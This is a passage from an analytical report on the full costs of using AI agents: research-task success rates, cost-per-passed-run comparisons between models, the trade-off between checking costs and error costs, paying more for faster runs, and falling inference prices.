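OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

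Inference is now a large part of the total cost, unlike in GDPval, where a GPT-5 attempt cost 76 cents. If a researcher costs $4,000 a day in salary and overheads, AI at list prices has to raise their output by 60% to pay for itself (own arithmetic). OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models, so its threshold is lower. High spending suggests the company finds the agents useful, but it doesn't measure the value of the extra research.

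The success rates matter most in deciding what to delegate. Suppose a three-hour task would cost $1,500 of the researcher's time, and checking the agent's work takes half an hour, or $250. With a 79% success rate, an attempt saves money if inference costs less than $935. With a 25% success rate, the limit is $125. These limits are this report's own calculations and assume the researcher redoes every failed task. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so the average may not apply to the rest of their work.

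### When do costs change the answer?

Two properties explain much of the difference between these cases: how cheaply someone can check a result, and how much a missed error costs. The table also includes a test of 17 models by Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that makes software for building websites. The classification is this section's own:

| Work | Checking a result | Missed error | Do full costs change the choice of model? | Do they change the decision to use AI? |
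|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rails tasks | Cheap | Usually small | Yes | No |
| Basic charts at Epoch | Cheap | Usually small | Hardly | No, already in use |
| Machine-checked proofs | Very cheap | Large | Hardly | Yes, in favour |
| Open-source patches | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | Depends on review time |
| Freelance projects | Expensive | Moderate | Yes, on cheaper projects | Depends on the project's price |
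| Epoch's research tasks | Expensive | Large | Yes, through repair costs | No, not ready unaided |
| Mammography | Expensive, but one trial covers many scans | Very large | No comparison of models | Strengthens the case for AI |

When checks are cheap and errors do little harm, inference and waiting make up most of the full cost, so a cost leaderboard is a good guide. In the Rails test, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both passed 58 of 63 runs. Fable cost $75 in total and Opus cost $120, or $1.29 and $2.07 per passed run (own arithmetic). Fable was also faster, with a median of 5.4 minutes compared with 9.7 for Opus. If waiting costs $1 a minute, the time saved is worth $4.30 per run, about six times the difference in inference cost (own arithmetic).

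When checks are cheap but errors are expensive, a task can be worth delegating after all costs are counted, even if the agent often fails. If each attempt at a proof costs $50 in inference and has a 10% chance of success, a valid proof costs an average of $500 in inference (own arithmetic). A stronger model may cost less per proof, but a valid proof from a weaker model is just as trustworthy.

When review is expensive, accuracy is more valuable, because each rejected result wastes a review. Ranking models by accuracy then tends to give the same order as ranking them by full cost, provided accuracy was measured on work like the user's own. A ranking based on a general index or on automatic tests may give a different order, as Epoch's test and the merge study show. Full costs reverse the accuracy ranking mainly when the more accurate model is much more expensive and the task isn't worth much,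 as with the cheaper freelance projects.

The user can also skip an expensive check if errors cost little. Someone who wants ten rough ideas for a logo doesn't need a professional review of each one. The hardest cases are those where both checks and errors are expensive. Cheaper tokens help little in these cases, and the user needs either a much lower error rate or evidence from many similar cases, as in the mammography trial.

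### Paying more for quality, speed or scale

A system can be worth using even if it costs more than the alternative. The readiness criterion compares costs at equal quality, but a hospital may pay extra to find more cancers, or a company to launch a product a month earlier. If a better model reduces the chance of a $1 million design error by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth up to $1,000 more per task (own arithmetic). Kan and colleagues chose GDPx's fields partly for this reason, and say that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many other tasks.

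Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price. A run that normally takes 50 minutes and costs $10 would take 20 minutes and cost $20. The faster service is worth buying if waiting costs more than about 33 cents a minute, or $20 an hour (own arithmetic). That is probably the case when an engineer can't continue without the result, but not when the engineer is asleep. Mowshowitz also thinks that Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, so paying for the best model makes sense mainly on difficult or long tasks.

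The argument from scale is strongest for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as most of the 123 proofs. It is weaker when each result needs a person's attention. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. The median Anthropic employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, though that may have other causes. An agent waiting overnight for an answer does little harm if nothing depends on its work, but adding agents helps little if their reviewers are already fully occupied.

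Falling prices will help most where inference is a large part of the bill. Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 headline that prices were falling 13-fold a year, faster than the 5- to 10-fold that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. After a year of that decline, a $150 attempt at a freelance project would cost about $12. At Fable 5's automation rate, the project price at which an attempt breaks even would fall from $950 to about $73 if review were free, but a $50 review would raise it to about $390 (own arithmetic).
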